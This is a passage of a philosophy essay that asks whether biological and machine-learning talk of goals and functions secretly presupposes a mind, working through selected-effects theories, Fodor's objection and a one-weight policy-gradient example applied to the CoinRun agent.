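Binswanger could claim only a weaker similarity: in both cases, one of the action's many effects has a special place in explaining why the action happens. But that is also true of a homing torpedo, whose steering exists because engineers wanted it to hit ships, not to leave a wake, and Binswanger denies that the torpedo has a goal. If he excludes it by requiring a survival benefit, he also excludes the believer. He could get the results he wants by requiring "a felt desire or a survival benefit", but listing the two together doesn't show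 that they are alike.

Dale's charge therefore succeeds against the claim that people and plants have goals in the same sense. The account of plants still isn't circular, because the four clauses never mention desire. But the charge does limit what we can infer from saying that a result "matters" to something. A drought matters to a tree in the sense that the tree may die, but it doesn't follow that the tree minds the drought.

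### Directive mechanisms and redundant goals

Enright suspects that Binswanger explains goals by means of a mechanism that already has a goal. She asks how his "directive mechanism" can be directive unless it is already aiming at something. She has the same worry about "organization", which the Oxford English Dictionary defines partly as the coordination of parts "for vital functioning". She also questions "mechanism", since machines serve ends that people have set.

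We can test this by describing a mechanism without these words. When light falls on one side of a young shoot, a growth hormone called auxin collects on the shaded side. The cells there lengthen more than those on the lit side, so the shoot bends towards the light. Here "directive" means only that the distribution of auxin determines which way the shoot bends, and "organization" means the arrangement of the parts. The phrase "terms of operation", which Enright lists among the concepts Binswanger took from consciousness, means which stimuli trigger the mechanism. The word "directive" does not appear in the definition on page 88.

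A botanist can group the hormone and the cells into a single mechanism by their joint effect, the bending, without supposing that the effect is a goal. This would answer Enright if she asked what else could make them one mechanism besides together serving to bring the shoot to the light. Her deeper conviction is that the immediate causes of living action are not reducible to ordinary mechanical ones. She gives little argument for it beyond "Life isn't like that", and cases like the shoot's bending count against it.

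The better this kind of translation works, the more open it is to Minto's objection that calling a complicated mechanical process teleological adds nothing. He compares the difference to that between a few trees and a forest. Binswanger replies that explaining something at the level of its parts does not necessarily remove the need to explain it as a whole.

That is true, but it doesn't answer Minto. "The shoot bent thirty degrees towards the window" describes the whole shoot and mentions no goal. To justify the word "goal", Binswanger has to appeal to the fourth clause, which says that shoots bend as they do partly because bending brought light to earlier plants. The word is then a convenient abbreviation for a claim about history, much as 2¹⁰⁰ abbreviates a long multiplication. Someone worried about circularity should welcome Minto's objection, because if the word adds nothing to its definition,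 it can't add the assumption of a mind.

### What we learn first and what comes first

Binswanger's account of how people acquire the concept of a goal may seem to make the concept depend on the mind again. In the chapter that New Ideal excerpts, he writes that anyone who applies teleological language to things other than people implies that "these entities operate on essentially the same terms as man does". If this implication were part of the meaning of "goal", saying that a plant has a goal would always compare the plant with a person.

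But the order in which people learn concepts can differ from the order in which things depend on one another. Children learn what "hot" means by touching hot things, though physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules, which existed long before anyone could feel it. Enright applies this point to goals, saying that our concept of teleology may come from our concept of purpose, but "in the ontology of being, purpose comes from teleology". Organisms grew and healed long before any could plan, and the ability to plan depends on a body that does these things.

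An objection based on where the concept of a goal comes from would also apply to the concept of a cause. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) describes the philosopher Hans Jonas's view that people first know causality through the effort of pushing against things that resist them. If Jonas is right, we get "cause" from our own experience of acting, just as we get "goal". Anyone who denies for that reason that plants have goals would also have to deny that one billiard ball causes another to move.

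Learning a concept also differs from recognising what falls under it. On page 28, Binswanger asks which properties of conscious action "make us view it as purposeful". According to Radcliffe, Minto and Khawaja both objected that he should have asked which properties make it purposeful. Radcliffe thinks the two questions can amount to the same thing, because something falls under a concept when it meets the definition. That is right if the definition lists features of the thing itself, as the four clauses do, but not if people are merely reporting an impression, since they readily see one dot on a screen as chasing another.

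Goal-directedness can be defined without starting from people. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), McShea and Babcock describe it in terms of persistence, which is returning to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, which is being able to take up that course from different starting points. A bacterium moving towards food shows both, though they say it obviously can't literally seek or know anything. They see human intention as a far more complex case of the same thing. This is probably the best evidence that the analogy with purpose is harmless, because it shows that a concept of goal-directedness can cover both bacteria and people without the analogy.

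A definition that doesn't presuppose purpose can still miss what people mean by a goal. This concept, for example, also covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. McShea and Babcock accept this and say that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, objects that definitions of this sort cannot exclude such cases. He also points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then give up, so persistence can hardly be what makes their actions purposeful.

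### Judging organisms as if they had purposes

Kant gives a reason to think that the analogy may cause trouble. He was interested in a purposiveness internal to organisms, and rejected the idea that natural things exist to be useful to others, as if rivers were there for navigation. Weber and Varela quote him as saying that an organism is a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". Its parts produce one another, and we think of each as existing for the sake of the others and of the whole. Kant held that, because of the way human understanding works, we have to regard such things as if someone had made them deliberately, but that this does not require any such maker to exist.

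Scholars disagree about how sceptical this makes Kant. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that for Kant the teleology in nature is only apparent. According to *Kant and Hegel on Teleology and Life* (Kreines, 2012), Kant claims that we can never know whether purposes truly explain anything natural, and Hegel replied that Kant's own analysis should have led him to say that they do. On either reading, someone who says that a plant has a goal is partly describing how people have to think.

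The four clauses seem to avoid this, because they explain a mechanism by earlier events and not by an idea of the whole. Kant thought that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass without appealing to purposes. Many people have since called Darwin that Newton, though Weber and Varela think Kant was right, because biologists had to rediscover how organisms organise themselves. A follower of Kant could still object that the clauses refer to an organism and its survival. If we can recognise an organism only by thinking of its parts as existing for the sake of the whole, then the word "organism" already presupposes purpose.

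I would answer this objection with Jonas's description of metabolism, in which an organism keeps its form while its matter is constantly replaced.

 Anyone can establish that much by tracing atoms through a tree, without thinking of the tree's parts as being for anything.

Jonas goes further. He thinks we know purposes are real because we feel our own wish to go on living, and can therefore recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. Weber and Varela conclude that even the simplest organisms have a subjective perspective. This may answer Kant, but it can't defend a neutral concept of a goal, because on this view goals still involve something like a mind, which every living thing is said to have.

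Other critics think that biologists' talk of purpose is only a figure of speech. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as the most common view, apart from creationism, among those who model biological teleology on psychology. Okasha develops a version of it, suggesting that the processes people call goal-directed may have in common only that they all remind us of someone pursuing an aim. These processes include a tadpole's development, a salmon's journey home and the regrowth of a salamander's limb, and we learn nothing about the others by understanding how one of them works. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none.

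Binswanger has a partial answer, because his four clauses give living processes a shared kind of history even where their mechanisms differ. But that history may give them functions rather than goals. Okasha discusses Wright's example of plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light suggest that their goal is to keep the light around them constant. The benefit that explains the behaviour is probably something correlated with the light level, such as avoiding predators. The four clauses pick out avoiding predators, but predicting what the plankton will do under a lamp requires knowing how they respond to light.

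### Restating the ascription

A reader can check a particular goal ascription by restating it without words of purpose, including "aims", "tries" and "in order to", and seeing whether it still explains the same facts. If it does, the original didn't depend on a purpose. Otherwise, the speaker was relying on something more than the restatement contains, and needs evidence for it.

Okasha's example of the *Portia* spider shows how a restatement can even improve on the original. The spider takes detours to reach its prey, losing sight of it on the way, and appears to plan its route. Experiments show that it follows a simple rule based on whether it sees horizontal lines. This rule explains the detours without reference to a plan.

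By contrast, past rewards may not fully explain why a rat presses a lever for food. Okasha describes a test from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which an experimenter makes the rat dislike the food and then sees whether it still presses. "Pressing brought food in the past" explains a rat that keeps pressing out of habit, but not one that stops, because the history of pressing and being fed is the same in both cases. To explain why a rat stops, we need to add something about its current state, such as a representation of the food as the result of pressing, together with its new dislike of the food. The word "goal" was standing in for these states, and the experiment provides evidence of them.

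For the CoinRun agent, a restatement might be: "Moves that ended at the coin brought a reward of 10, the update rule made those moves more probable, and so the agent makes them again when the screen looks similar." This explains the agent's play in familiar levels without attributing a purpose to it. Binswanger would not accept it as a description of a goal, because it does not mention survival. It also gives no reason to expect the agent to turn back for a coin that someone has moved. Anyone who expects this is relying on something about the agent as it is now, as with the rat that stops pressing, and the agent's training history is not enough to establish it.

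## Whether selection for an effect can be stated without a mind

In 1973 Larry Wright set out to define "function" once for hearts and windscreen wipers alike, so his formula mentions neither natural selection nor designers. Its first clause requires a thing to be there because of what it does, and its second requires the thing to do this as a result of being there. Only the "because" in the first clause could involve a mind. It does for wipers, Garson's example in *Function and Teleology*, since manufacturers fit them because they know wipers clear water from the glass. Hearts need a different explanation, and their pumping seems to come too late to provide it, since a heart has to exist before it can pump. Allen, Bekoff and Lauder, in *Nature's Purposes*, deal with the timing by separating a type of trait from its instances. Earlier hearts pumped, and this helps to explain why animals now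 have hearts, even though no heart came into existence through its own pumping. Wright's formula needs this distinction, though he did not draw it explicitly.

Read this way, the formula counts too many effects as functions. Garson retells Christopher Boorse's story of a laboratory hose that springs a leak. The escaping chemical knocks out any scientist who comes to seal the leak, so the leak is there because it knocks out scientists, which is itself a result of the leak being there. This satisfies both clauses of the formula, yet hardly anyone would say the leak's function is to knock out scientists.

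Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) identifies a trait's function with the effect for which natural selection selected it. So a heart's function is whatever hearts did that helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused the genes for hearts to spread. Binswanger's measure was survival rather than passing on genes. On Neander's account, Boorse's leak has no function, because it has no ancestors and did not displace another leak that was worse at knocking people out.

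The definition of "proper function" in Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) applies to words, customs and learned behaviour as well as organs. In her rough version, a thing can have F as its proper function in two ways. In the first, the thing is a copy of earlier things, the copied properties helped those things do F, and the thing exists because they did F. In the second, it is the product of a device that has F as its own function and normally achieves F by making things of that sort. For example, a cuttlefish on a laboratory chessboard may take on a pattern that no ancestor wore. The mechanism that produced the pattern has the function of hiding the animal, and the pattern inherits that function. For Millikan, "normally" refers to the conditions in which earlier devices did F and multiplied as a result, and does not express approval.

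Other scientific-sounding definitions do less well. Mayr took the term "teleonomic" from the biologist Colin Pittendrigh and applied it to processes controlled by a program. He defined a program as coded information that leads a process "toward a given end". Garson points out that this definition still mentions an end. He adds that most accounts of biological information rely on function, so using them to define function would be circular.

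Because Neander and Millikan rely on history, they must deny that some working hearts have a function. Millikan imagines scattered molecules coming together by chance to form your exact double. Its heart would pump as well as yours but would have no function, because it wasn't copied from anything. Millikan accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold. She is proposing what underlies cases of function, as chemists did when they identified water with H₂O, rather than reporting what people mean by the word. She can therefore agree that William Harvey knew in 1628 what hearts were for, although he had never heard of natural selection. But your double would also behave exactly as you do, so a history of selection can't be necessary for predicting behaviour.

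### Pumping and thumping

A strong heartbeat moves more blood and makes more noise than a weak one. The invented figures below show how pumping can explain the spread of strong hearts even when noise always accompanies the pumping.

| Heart | Does it occur? | Chance of living to breed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and loud | Yes | 60% |
| Weak and quiet | Yes | 50% |
| Strong but muffled | No | 60% |
| Weak but amplified | No | 50% |

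Among the animals that exist, the loudness of the heart is correlated with survival exactly as well as its strength is. With the imaginary hearts, which vary the two separately, muffling a strong heart doesn't reduce survival and amplifying a weak one doesn't improve it, so the ten-point difference comes from the pumping. Pumping helps because moving blood delivers oxygen, which noise does not. This would be true even if nobody had ever wanted blood to circulate or thought about it.

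The noise does occasionally help. Garson mentions a patient whose heart sounds alert a doctor to a dangerous condition. The sounds then partly explain why the patient is alive and the heart is still there. This satisfies Wright's formula but not Neander's definition, because no such episode explains why animals have hearts.

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave this distinction its usual names in 1984, using a child's toy as his example. The toy is a closed tube divided by plates whose holes get smaller from each plate to the next. Inside are balls of several sizes, with one colour for each size. After a good shake, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, because they ended up at the bottom, but selection *for* small size only, because their size let them through. The small balls would still reach the bottom if they were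 painted red, and a large ball would reach it if it were shrunk enough.

Someone made the toy and someone shook it, but it would still select for size if the child shaking it wanted green balls. The child's wish cannot turn selection for size into selection for colour, so "selection for" does not mean "what the chooser had in view", even when there is a chooser.

### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, denied that biologists were entitled to this distinction. He argued the point alone at first, and then in a 2010 book with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. The argument runs roughly as follows:

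1. Some traits always occur together in a population, so if one of them spreads, the other does too.
2. "Selected for" nevertheless distinguishes between them, as when biologists say that selection was for pumping and not for thumping.
3. The distinction depends on what would have happened if the traits had come apart, which they never did.
4. Only two things could settle what would have happened: a mind that had one trait in view and not the other, or a law that connects one trait and not the other with success.
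5. Evolution has no mind.
6. It has no such laws either, because whether a trait helps an animal depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings.
7. So nothing makes it true that selection was for one trait and not the other.

A cat breeder is an example of what Fodor means by a mind in step 4. White cats with blue eyes are often deaf. Someone who breeds them for their looks will also get deaf cats, but we can say which trait she selected for because we can ask her.

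Fodor's example from nature is a frog that snaps at small dark things moving past it. In its pond these are always flies. Every snap that caught a fly also caught a small dark speck, so the same frogs would have prospered whichever of the two the snapping was "for". *Against Fodor* explains that he uses the frog to ask whether selection could settle what a state of the animal's mind is about. Philosophers like Millikan hoped it could, but Fodor thought that this assumed what it was meant to explain. He said that "selected for" behaves just like "believes that". A person may believe that a fly is passing without believing that a speck is passing, even if every speck is a fly. Philosophers call such contexts intensional (with an "s"), meaning that replacing one term with another that applies to exactly the same things can turn a true statement into a false one.

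Causal statements do this too, as Sober (2008) points out. "The ball fell through because it was small" is true, and "the ball fell through because it was green" is false, even though the small balls and the green balls are the same balls. This difference doesn't require the tube to have beliefs. Step 4 therefore omits the possibility that an ordinary causal process makes the difference between the two traits. Sober reports that Fodor conceded this about the toy. When all the marbles in a batch are both round and red, there can be selection for being round and not for being red. Sober thinks the same is true of natural selection.

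In their review of the 2010 book, Ned Block and Philip Kitcher also appealed to causes. Traits that always occur together can still have different effects, and a biologist can find out which effects mattered by separating the traits in an experiment or asking what would have happened had they been separate. To tell whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings, we can ask how white bears would have fared in an orange landscape. Fodor agreed that such tests can distinguish the two, but he objected that the theory of natural selection does not. If every case depends on its own mechanism, as the toy depends on its holes, then there are many kinds of selecting and no general theory of selection.

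That may be a problem for the theory, though I doubt it is a large one.

Evolutionary biology does contain general statements, but they are conditional. Take a population of 10 males and 30 females that produces 60 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the males average 6 young each and the females 2. If sons take no more resources to raise than daughters, parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and an inherited tendency to have sons will spread until the sexes are about equal in number. This reasoning, which Ronald Fisher made famous in 1930, applies to imaginary populations as well as real ones. It is closer to arithmetic than to a law of physics, but we can still use it to work out what would have happened under different conditions.

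Explaining a particular trait doesn't require a general theory of selection, just as an investigator can establish that ice caused a crash without a law about ice and crashes. Once Fodor grants that a mechanism can determine which of two properties was selected for, selection for a property no longer requires a mind, and his argument fails as a charge of circularity.

### What the frog leaves unsettled

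Counterfactual tests can separate a heart's pumping from its thumping because the two are different effects, and only pumping leads to survival. The frog is a harder case because the effects of its snapping form a single chain. A frog will snap at lead pellets flicked past it, which give it no food, and will go hungry among white flies that it can't see. So flies set off the snap because they are small and dark, and snapping helped because they are edible. When the frog snaps at a speck, it gets a fly in its mouth, which puts food in its stomach, which keeps it alive to breed. If any of these links had been missing, the snapping would not have spread. A biologist can truthfully say that snapping was selected for catching specks, for catching flies or for getting food, and no test of causes will show that only one of these is right.

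Philosophers who agree about selected effects still disagree about what a frog's perception represents. In their later writings, Millikan favours food, and Neander favours something small, dark and moving. Both appeal to the same history of selection, but they differ over which part of it matters in explaining a mind.

Some pairs of properties can't be separated even in imagination. A hole that admits only triangles admits only figures with three sides and only figures with three angles, and there is no fact about which property it selects for. This seems harmless, because nobody could act on the difference. In the frog's case the difference matters, because a zookeeper who thinks the snapping is "for flies" may not understand why the frog is eating pellets.

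The sample claim about CoinRun resembles the frog's case more than the heart's. While the coin was always at the far right, running right led to the coin, and the coin led to the reward. "Selected for reaching coins" is true because moving the coin would have moved the reward. "Selected for running right" is also true. Neither description requires a mind to state, and so far we can't predict from either where the agent will go when the coin is somewhere else.

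### Whether selection needs organisms that strive

The writer Stephen Talbott locates the circularity further back, in the variation, inheritance and struggle for survival that natural selection requires. In *Natural Selection and the Purposes of Life* (2020), he objects that all three consist of things organisms do in order to live and reproduce. Cells copy and repair their DNA, parents produce eggs, and animals look for food. Selection is supposed to explain why these activities are purposive, so the explanation, he argues, is circular. He quotes the philosopher Georg Toepfer, who argues that evolutionary theory presupposes organised, regulated systems and therefore cannot be the foundation of teleology.

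Selection requires only that some variants leave more copies than others because of some difference between them. Darwin wrote of a "struggle for existence", but he said he used the term in a large and metaphorical sense, and he applied it to a plant at the edge of a desert.

Talbott argues that organisms manage their mutations, which are therefore not random. He cites a finding that cells' own repair systems are necessary for nearly all the mutations that ultraviolet light causes in bacteria, and for about 90 per cent of those caused by ionising radiation. But Allen and colleagues explain that "random" here means undirected. A repair enzyme that miscopies a damaged stretch of DNA helps cause a mutation, but Talbott would have to show that the enzyme also makes useful mutations more likely than useless ones.

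Experiments on molecules give the best answer to the charge that selection requires something to strive. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA from a virus into a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. They repeatedly moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube, leaving less and less time between transfers. Strands that had lost part of their length were quicker to copy, so they left more copies and replaced the longer ones, even though RNA does not try to stay alive. By the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its original length.

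Talbott could reply that the enzyme came from living cells and that scientists ran the experiment. Both are true, but neither is a reason to say the RNA was striving. The scientists' timetable determined which strands got through, just as the holes in Sober's toy determine which balls get through.

The experiment doesn't explain how the first copying systems arose, and selection can't explain it either, because it requires copies. Talbott is right that preserving a trait is different from originating it, and Toepfer is right that selection doesn't account for all the order in living things. But a system can be organised without having a mind. Someone persuaded by Toepfer has a reason to prefer the organisational theory of functions, which is also stated without reference to wanting.

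Talbott gives a better example in a longer essay, *Evolution and the Purposes of Life*, in The New Atlantis. A certain flatworm, when turned on its back, rights itself with a spiral twist that begins at the head. Experimenters cut a triangular piece from the middle of a worm and laid it upside down. With no head to begin the twist, the piece curled one edge under itself, fixed that edge to the plate and flopped over, which presumably none of its ancestors had done. Talbott sees an intelligence at work. Millikan's notion of a derived function offers another explanation, provided the piece contains a mechanism whose function is to right the animal and which produced the new movement. Physiologists would have to determine whether it does. Even so, "function" seems too weak a word for what the piece did, because it reached the usual result by unusual means, and a history of selection leaves out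 that flexibility.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, maintains that every goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, and that artifacts get their functions from agents' goals. If he is right, a history of selection cannot produce a goal by itself. But he is objecting to the step from function to goal. Short strands of RNA can still spread because they are short, even in a world without goals.

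Selection may not require copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recent theories, by Frédéric Bouchard and by Garson, in which things can be selected by lasting longer, or by being retained by an organism, rather than by reproducing more. These theories could explain how a connection between nerve cells acquires a function within one lifetime, if it outlasts other connections because of what it does. But they risk repeating the problem of Boorse's leak. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody would say a pebble has the goal of lasting. A theory that requires less of the things selected is easier to state without a mind, but it also explains less about goals.

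### Whether functions depend on an observer's values

John Searle argued in 1995 that nature contains no functions. Hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, he said, but pumping is their *function* only relative to the value we place on survival. If we valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, the heart's function would be to thump. He argued that anyone who defines functions by their history faces a dilemma. Either functions are only causes, with nothing especially functional about them, or the word "function" implies a standard that a heart can meet or fail to meet, and that standard comes from us.

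A change in values would not change the history, though. Even if people valued the heart's thump above everything else, animals would still have hearts because hearts pumped blood. A defender of selected effects can therefore accept that functions are only causes. Searle meant this as a criticism, but it should reassure someone worried about circularity, because an explanation that consists only of causes cannot contain a hidden purpose.

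Millikan insists that a diseased heart has the function of pumping even if it can't pump, just as a defective can opener is still for opening cans. The standard here need only be what earlier hearts did, as with the heart that pumps against a clot, and applying it doesn't imply that pumping would be good. Suppose that some strains of a cold virus spread better than others because they make people sneeze more. Making people sneeze is then a selected effect of whatever in the virus causes it, and a doctor who wants the virus to fail can agree that it is.

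Searle is right about anyone who uses "function" to mean more than selection for an effect. Someone who concludes from a thing's function that the thing ought to perform it, or that somebody should repair the thing, has added a value that no history of selection supplies.

### How to write a selection history

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz, whom Garson quotes, said that cats have sharp, curved claws "to catch mice with", and explained that this was a plain statement about survival value and selection. It has the form of a statement of purpose, but we can replace it with four statements about causes:

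1. The variants. The ancestors of cats differed in the sharpness of their claws, and their young inherited the difference.
2. The effect. Sharper claws held struggling prey more often than blunter ones.
3. The causal route to retention. Cats that caught more prey were better fed and raised more young, so sharper claws became more common.
4. What would have happened without the effect. If blunt claws had held prey just as well, sharp ones would not have spread by this route, however good they were for climbing trees.

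The fourth statement prevents the most mistakes, because a speaker making it has to separate holding prey from everything else sharp claws do. If sharp claws would have spread anyway because they helped cats climb, then Lorenz named the wrong effect, or only one of several.

Leaving out the variants is a common fault. Garson describes a small population in which a version of a gene that has no benefit spreads by chance to every animal. The environment then changes so that any animal without it would die. The gene persists because of what it does, but it was not selected over an alternative, because every animal already had it. Garson calls a theory "weak" if it still counts the gene's effect as a function, and "strong" if it requires selection among variants. Someone who holds the weak theory should say that the gene persisted because of its effect, not that it was selected for that effect.

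A claim about selection should also specify the period it covers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, feathers might have spread through mating displays and later persisted because they kept animals warm or helped them fly. "Feathers were selected for display" could then be true of one period and false of another. In some cases the effect depends on how common the trait is. A tendency to have sons, for example, stops being an advantage once the sexes are equal in number.

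Most of the selection history of the CoinRun agent is easy to state. The effect was reaching the coin. The update rule retained the moves that led there by strengthening them, and it would not have strengthened them as it did without the reward. The variants are harder to identify because training adjusted a single network. If there were variants, they may have been the different moves that network tried.

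## Whether training is selection of the right kind

Training adjusts a single network, so we may be misapplying Darwin's explanation when we say that training selected the network for an effect. To find out, we have to look at a single update, which works differently in the two main kinds of training.

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe SmartCredit, an imaginary program that scores loan applicants. Its programmers feed it millions of old cases and calculate the error between each output and the score a human assessor gave. Cappelen and Dever write that the program responds by "trying to redesign its neural network".

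The word "trying" implies a purpose, but the arithmetic can be described without it. Suppose the network is a single weight that multiplies its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight is 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. As the weight increases from 1, the error starts to fall at a rate of 16 per unit of weight. This rate can be found by calculus or estimated by testing a slightly larger weight. With a step size of 0.05, the program adds 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to the weight. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. Training a large network means doing this to all its weights at once, many times, with different examples.

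Reinforcement learning produced the CoinRun agent. In this kind of training, nobody gives the network the right answers, and each update depends only on the reward for what the network did.

### A policy with one weight

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action. Take one that chooses between A and B and has a single weight, θ. It picks A with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

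which is one half when θ is 0 and approaches 1 as θ grows. A pays 1, B pays 0, θ starts at 0 and the step size is 1.

The update multiplies the reward by the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives the general form of this rule. When the policy picks A, the reward is 1 and the slope is 1 − p, so θ rises by 1 − p. When it picks B, the reward is 0, so θ doesn't change. The policy picks A with probability p, so the average change in θ is p(1 − p). At the start this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and an update of that size raises p from 0.50 to about 0.56. The next average update is again about 0.25 and raises p to about 0.62. Subtracting the expected reward from each reward, as CoinRun's training does, makes individual updates vary less without changing their average.

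Now let A also make a noise that earns nothing. The noise becomes more frequent exactly as fast as the paid result does, since both occur whenever the policy picks A. To separate them, we can write the average update for any pair of payments:

average change in θ = p(1 − p) × (payment for A − payment for B)

If A is silenced, the first update is still 0.25 because the rewards are unchanged. The update falls to zero if A still makes its noise but its result is no longer rewarded. "Training selected A for its rewarded result and not for its noise" is a short way of stating these two facts, and both can be stated without mentioning what anyone wanted. Here the update rule separates two effects that always occur together, which Fodor thought only a mind or a law could do.

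None of this shows what the policy represents. After two updates the policy is still one number, about 0.5, which would be the same whether A was pulling a lever or telling a lie. The policy takes no input, so it can't carry information about the reward or the noise. If A pulls a lever that opens a hatch that releases the thing we reward, breaking any of these links stops the reward. Training would then have selected A for every step, just as natural selection favoured the frog's snap both for catching specks and for catching flies.

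The policy also does not respond to the loss of its reward. If the rewards stop after the second update, further training changes the policy by zero on average, so it keeps picking A about 62 per cent of the time. A rat behaves in much the same way when it keeps pressing a lever out of habit after it has come to dislike the food.

### How training compares with natural selection

| | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning | Supervised learning |
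|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Organisms in a population differ | One network tries different actions | The program calculates what small changes to the weights would do |
| Copying | Offspring inherit traits | None needed | None needed |
| Retention | Traits that help their bearers breed become common | Actions that paid become more probable | Weights settle where further changes would not reduce the error |
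| Direction | Mutations are undirected | Trials are partly random, but updates follow the reward | Every update follows the slope of the error |

In one respect reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than it looks. Suppose that two strains of bacteria, A and B, each make up half of a culture, and that every A leaves three copies while every B leaves two. A's share in the next generation is 3/5, or 0.60. In general, if A's share is p,

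change in A's share = p(1 − p) × (copies per A − copies per B) ÷ average copies

The factor p(1 − p) also appears in the update for the policy. It measures variation, so it is largest when A and B are equally common and zero when one is missing. Just as selection can't spread a strain that isn't in the culture, reinforcement can't strengthen an action that the policy never tries. One formula changes a weight and the other a share, but both require variants and depend on a difference in their effects.

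Supervised learning doesn't need the variants. If a programmer labels A as the right answer, the usual error measure makes θ rise by 1 − p, whatever the policy would have picked. When p is 0.01, θ rises by 0.99, compared with an average of 0.0099 under reinforcement. Supervised learning can therefore quickly teach a network an answer it almost never gave, which makes it more like correction than selection among variants.

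Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, nevertheless argue that this kind of training gives the parts of a language model functions. They need this claim because some philosophers, including Millikan and Neander, hold that an inner state can represent something only if it has the right function. Goldstein and Levinstein say that arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error during training are more likely to last, just as traits that improve fitness are. On their account, the function of an arrangement is therefore whatever it did to reduce the error.

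They concede that training differs from natural selection in one important way, since mutations are random while each change to the weights goes in the direction of lower error. They think this doesn't matter, because in both cases an optimisation process "creates a clear sense of a goal". This is a poor answer to the worry about circularity, because whether such a process creates a goal is the point in dispute. Most biologists would also deny that natural selection has a goal.

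A better reason is that a selected effect has to explain why something is there, and it can do so even when variation is directed. If a chemical made sharp claws common among kittens regardless of what the claws were good for, the chemical would explain part of why the claws are there, and catching prey would explain less. Nothing comparable happens in the one-weight network, because the effect on the error determines the direction of change. That direction comes from a slope, and following a slope requires no foresight.

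The disanalogy does affect what we can infer from a weight's survival. When the weight in the small network went from 1 to 1.8, no network with a weight of 1.8 had yet produced any output, so the effects of the new value can't explain why the weight took it. They can only help explain why later updates barely changed it. But updates also don't change a weight that has no influence on the output, since its slope is zero. So a weight's survival through training is no evidence that it has a function. We have to ask whether an update would have changed the weight if it had contributed something different.

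### Retention without copying

Neither kind of training needs copying, so the theory of functions most likely to cover them is one that lets a thing gain a function just by outlasting others. Garson (2016) defends this theory in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, but requires the thing and those it outlasts to belong to the same population.

Garson's main example comes from the brain. If an experimenter covers one eye of a newborn kitten for a few months, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps neurons that respond to both. Connections from the open eye must be displacing those from the covered one. Garson concludes that the connections that last have the function of carrying visual information, since that is why they lasted. In his view, connections that only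 grow stronger with use, without displacing others, gain no new function.

The one-weight policy seems to qualify. Garson counts trial-and-error learning as selection, and the probabilities of A and B add up to 1, so A can become more likely only if B becomes less likely. The weights of a large network are harder to treat as competitors. A single update can strengthen thousands of them together, much as use strengthens connections in the brain, and none has to shrink for another to grow. A supervised classifier's possible outputs do compete, because a higher probability for "panda" means lower ones elsewhere. But an output becomes more likely by matching labels, and this can happen without the output ever having been tried.

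Garson requires the variants to interact in order to rule out cases like the hard pebbles on a beach. Critics replied with the example of rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, and in 2024 Garson accepted that the theory needed substantial revision. Its scope is still under discussion. In *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, Dussault and Bouchard (2025) consider whether it suits ecology better than the older theory does. Garson intended the theory for biology, not artifacts, so anyone who applies it to software has to defend that extension.

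Brandon Conley, one of his critics, would keep the requirement of copying. He thinks a synapse that outlasts others has only a derived function, which it gets from a pruning mechanism that evolved to produce such synapses. If we treat networks the same way, a trained weight gets its function from the training program, which gets its own function from the people who wrote it. This is not a problem if we only want to know what the weight is for. But the more ambitious claim, that a purpose arose where there was none, requires a function that isn't derived, so the effect itself must explain what the update kept.

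Behavior learned through reinforcement learning can be given a selection explanation. "The update made heading for the coin more probable because doing so had brought reward" has the structure of one, whether or not a biologist would call the behavior "selected". For supervised learning, it's safer to say that training adjusted the network until its outputs matched the labels.

### Why a function may not be a goal

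Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, accepts that both kinds of training create functions but argues that only reinforcement learning creates goals. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who described action as behaviour governed by thought. On Dretske's account, an output is an action when it meets three conditions:

1. Internal states of a certain type correlate with some feature of the environment.
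2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet, finds it tasty and learns to eat red pellets. A state of its visual system comes to trigger pecking because that state correlates with red pellets. Dretske's requirement of learning excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett objected that it's unclear why learning should count when evolution and design don't. Butlin admits there is more to say about this, but grants Dretske the requirement.

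Butlin then argues that the conditions are too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by supervised training to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it presumably correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected this pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but Butlin thinks it pursues no goal. Its function is to classify pictures, just as a heart's function is to pump blood, and having a function doesn't make a heart an agent.

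What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. His contrasting example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score. DQN estimates Q, the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given situation, and corrects each estimate by a fraction of

reward + γ × (best estimate in the next situation) − (present estimate)

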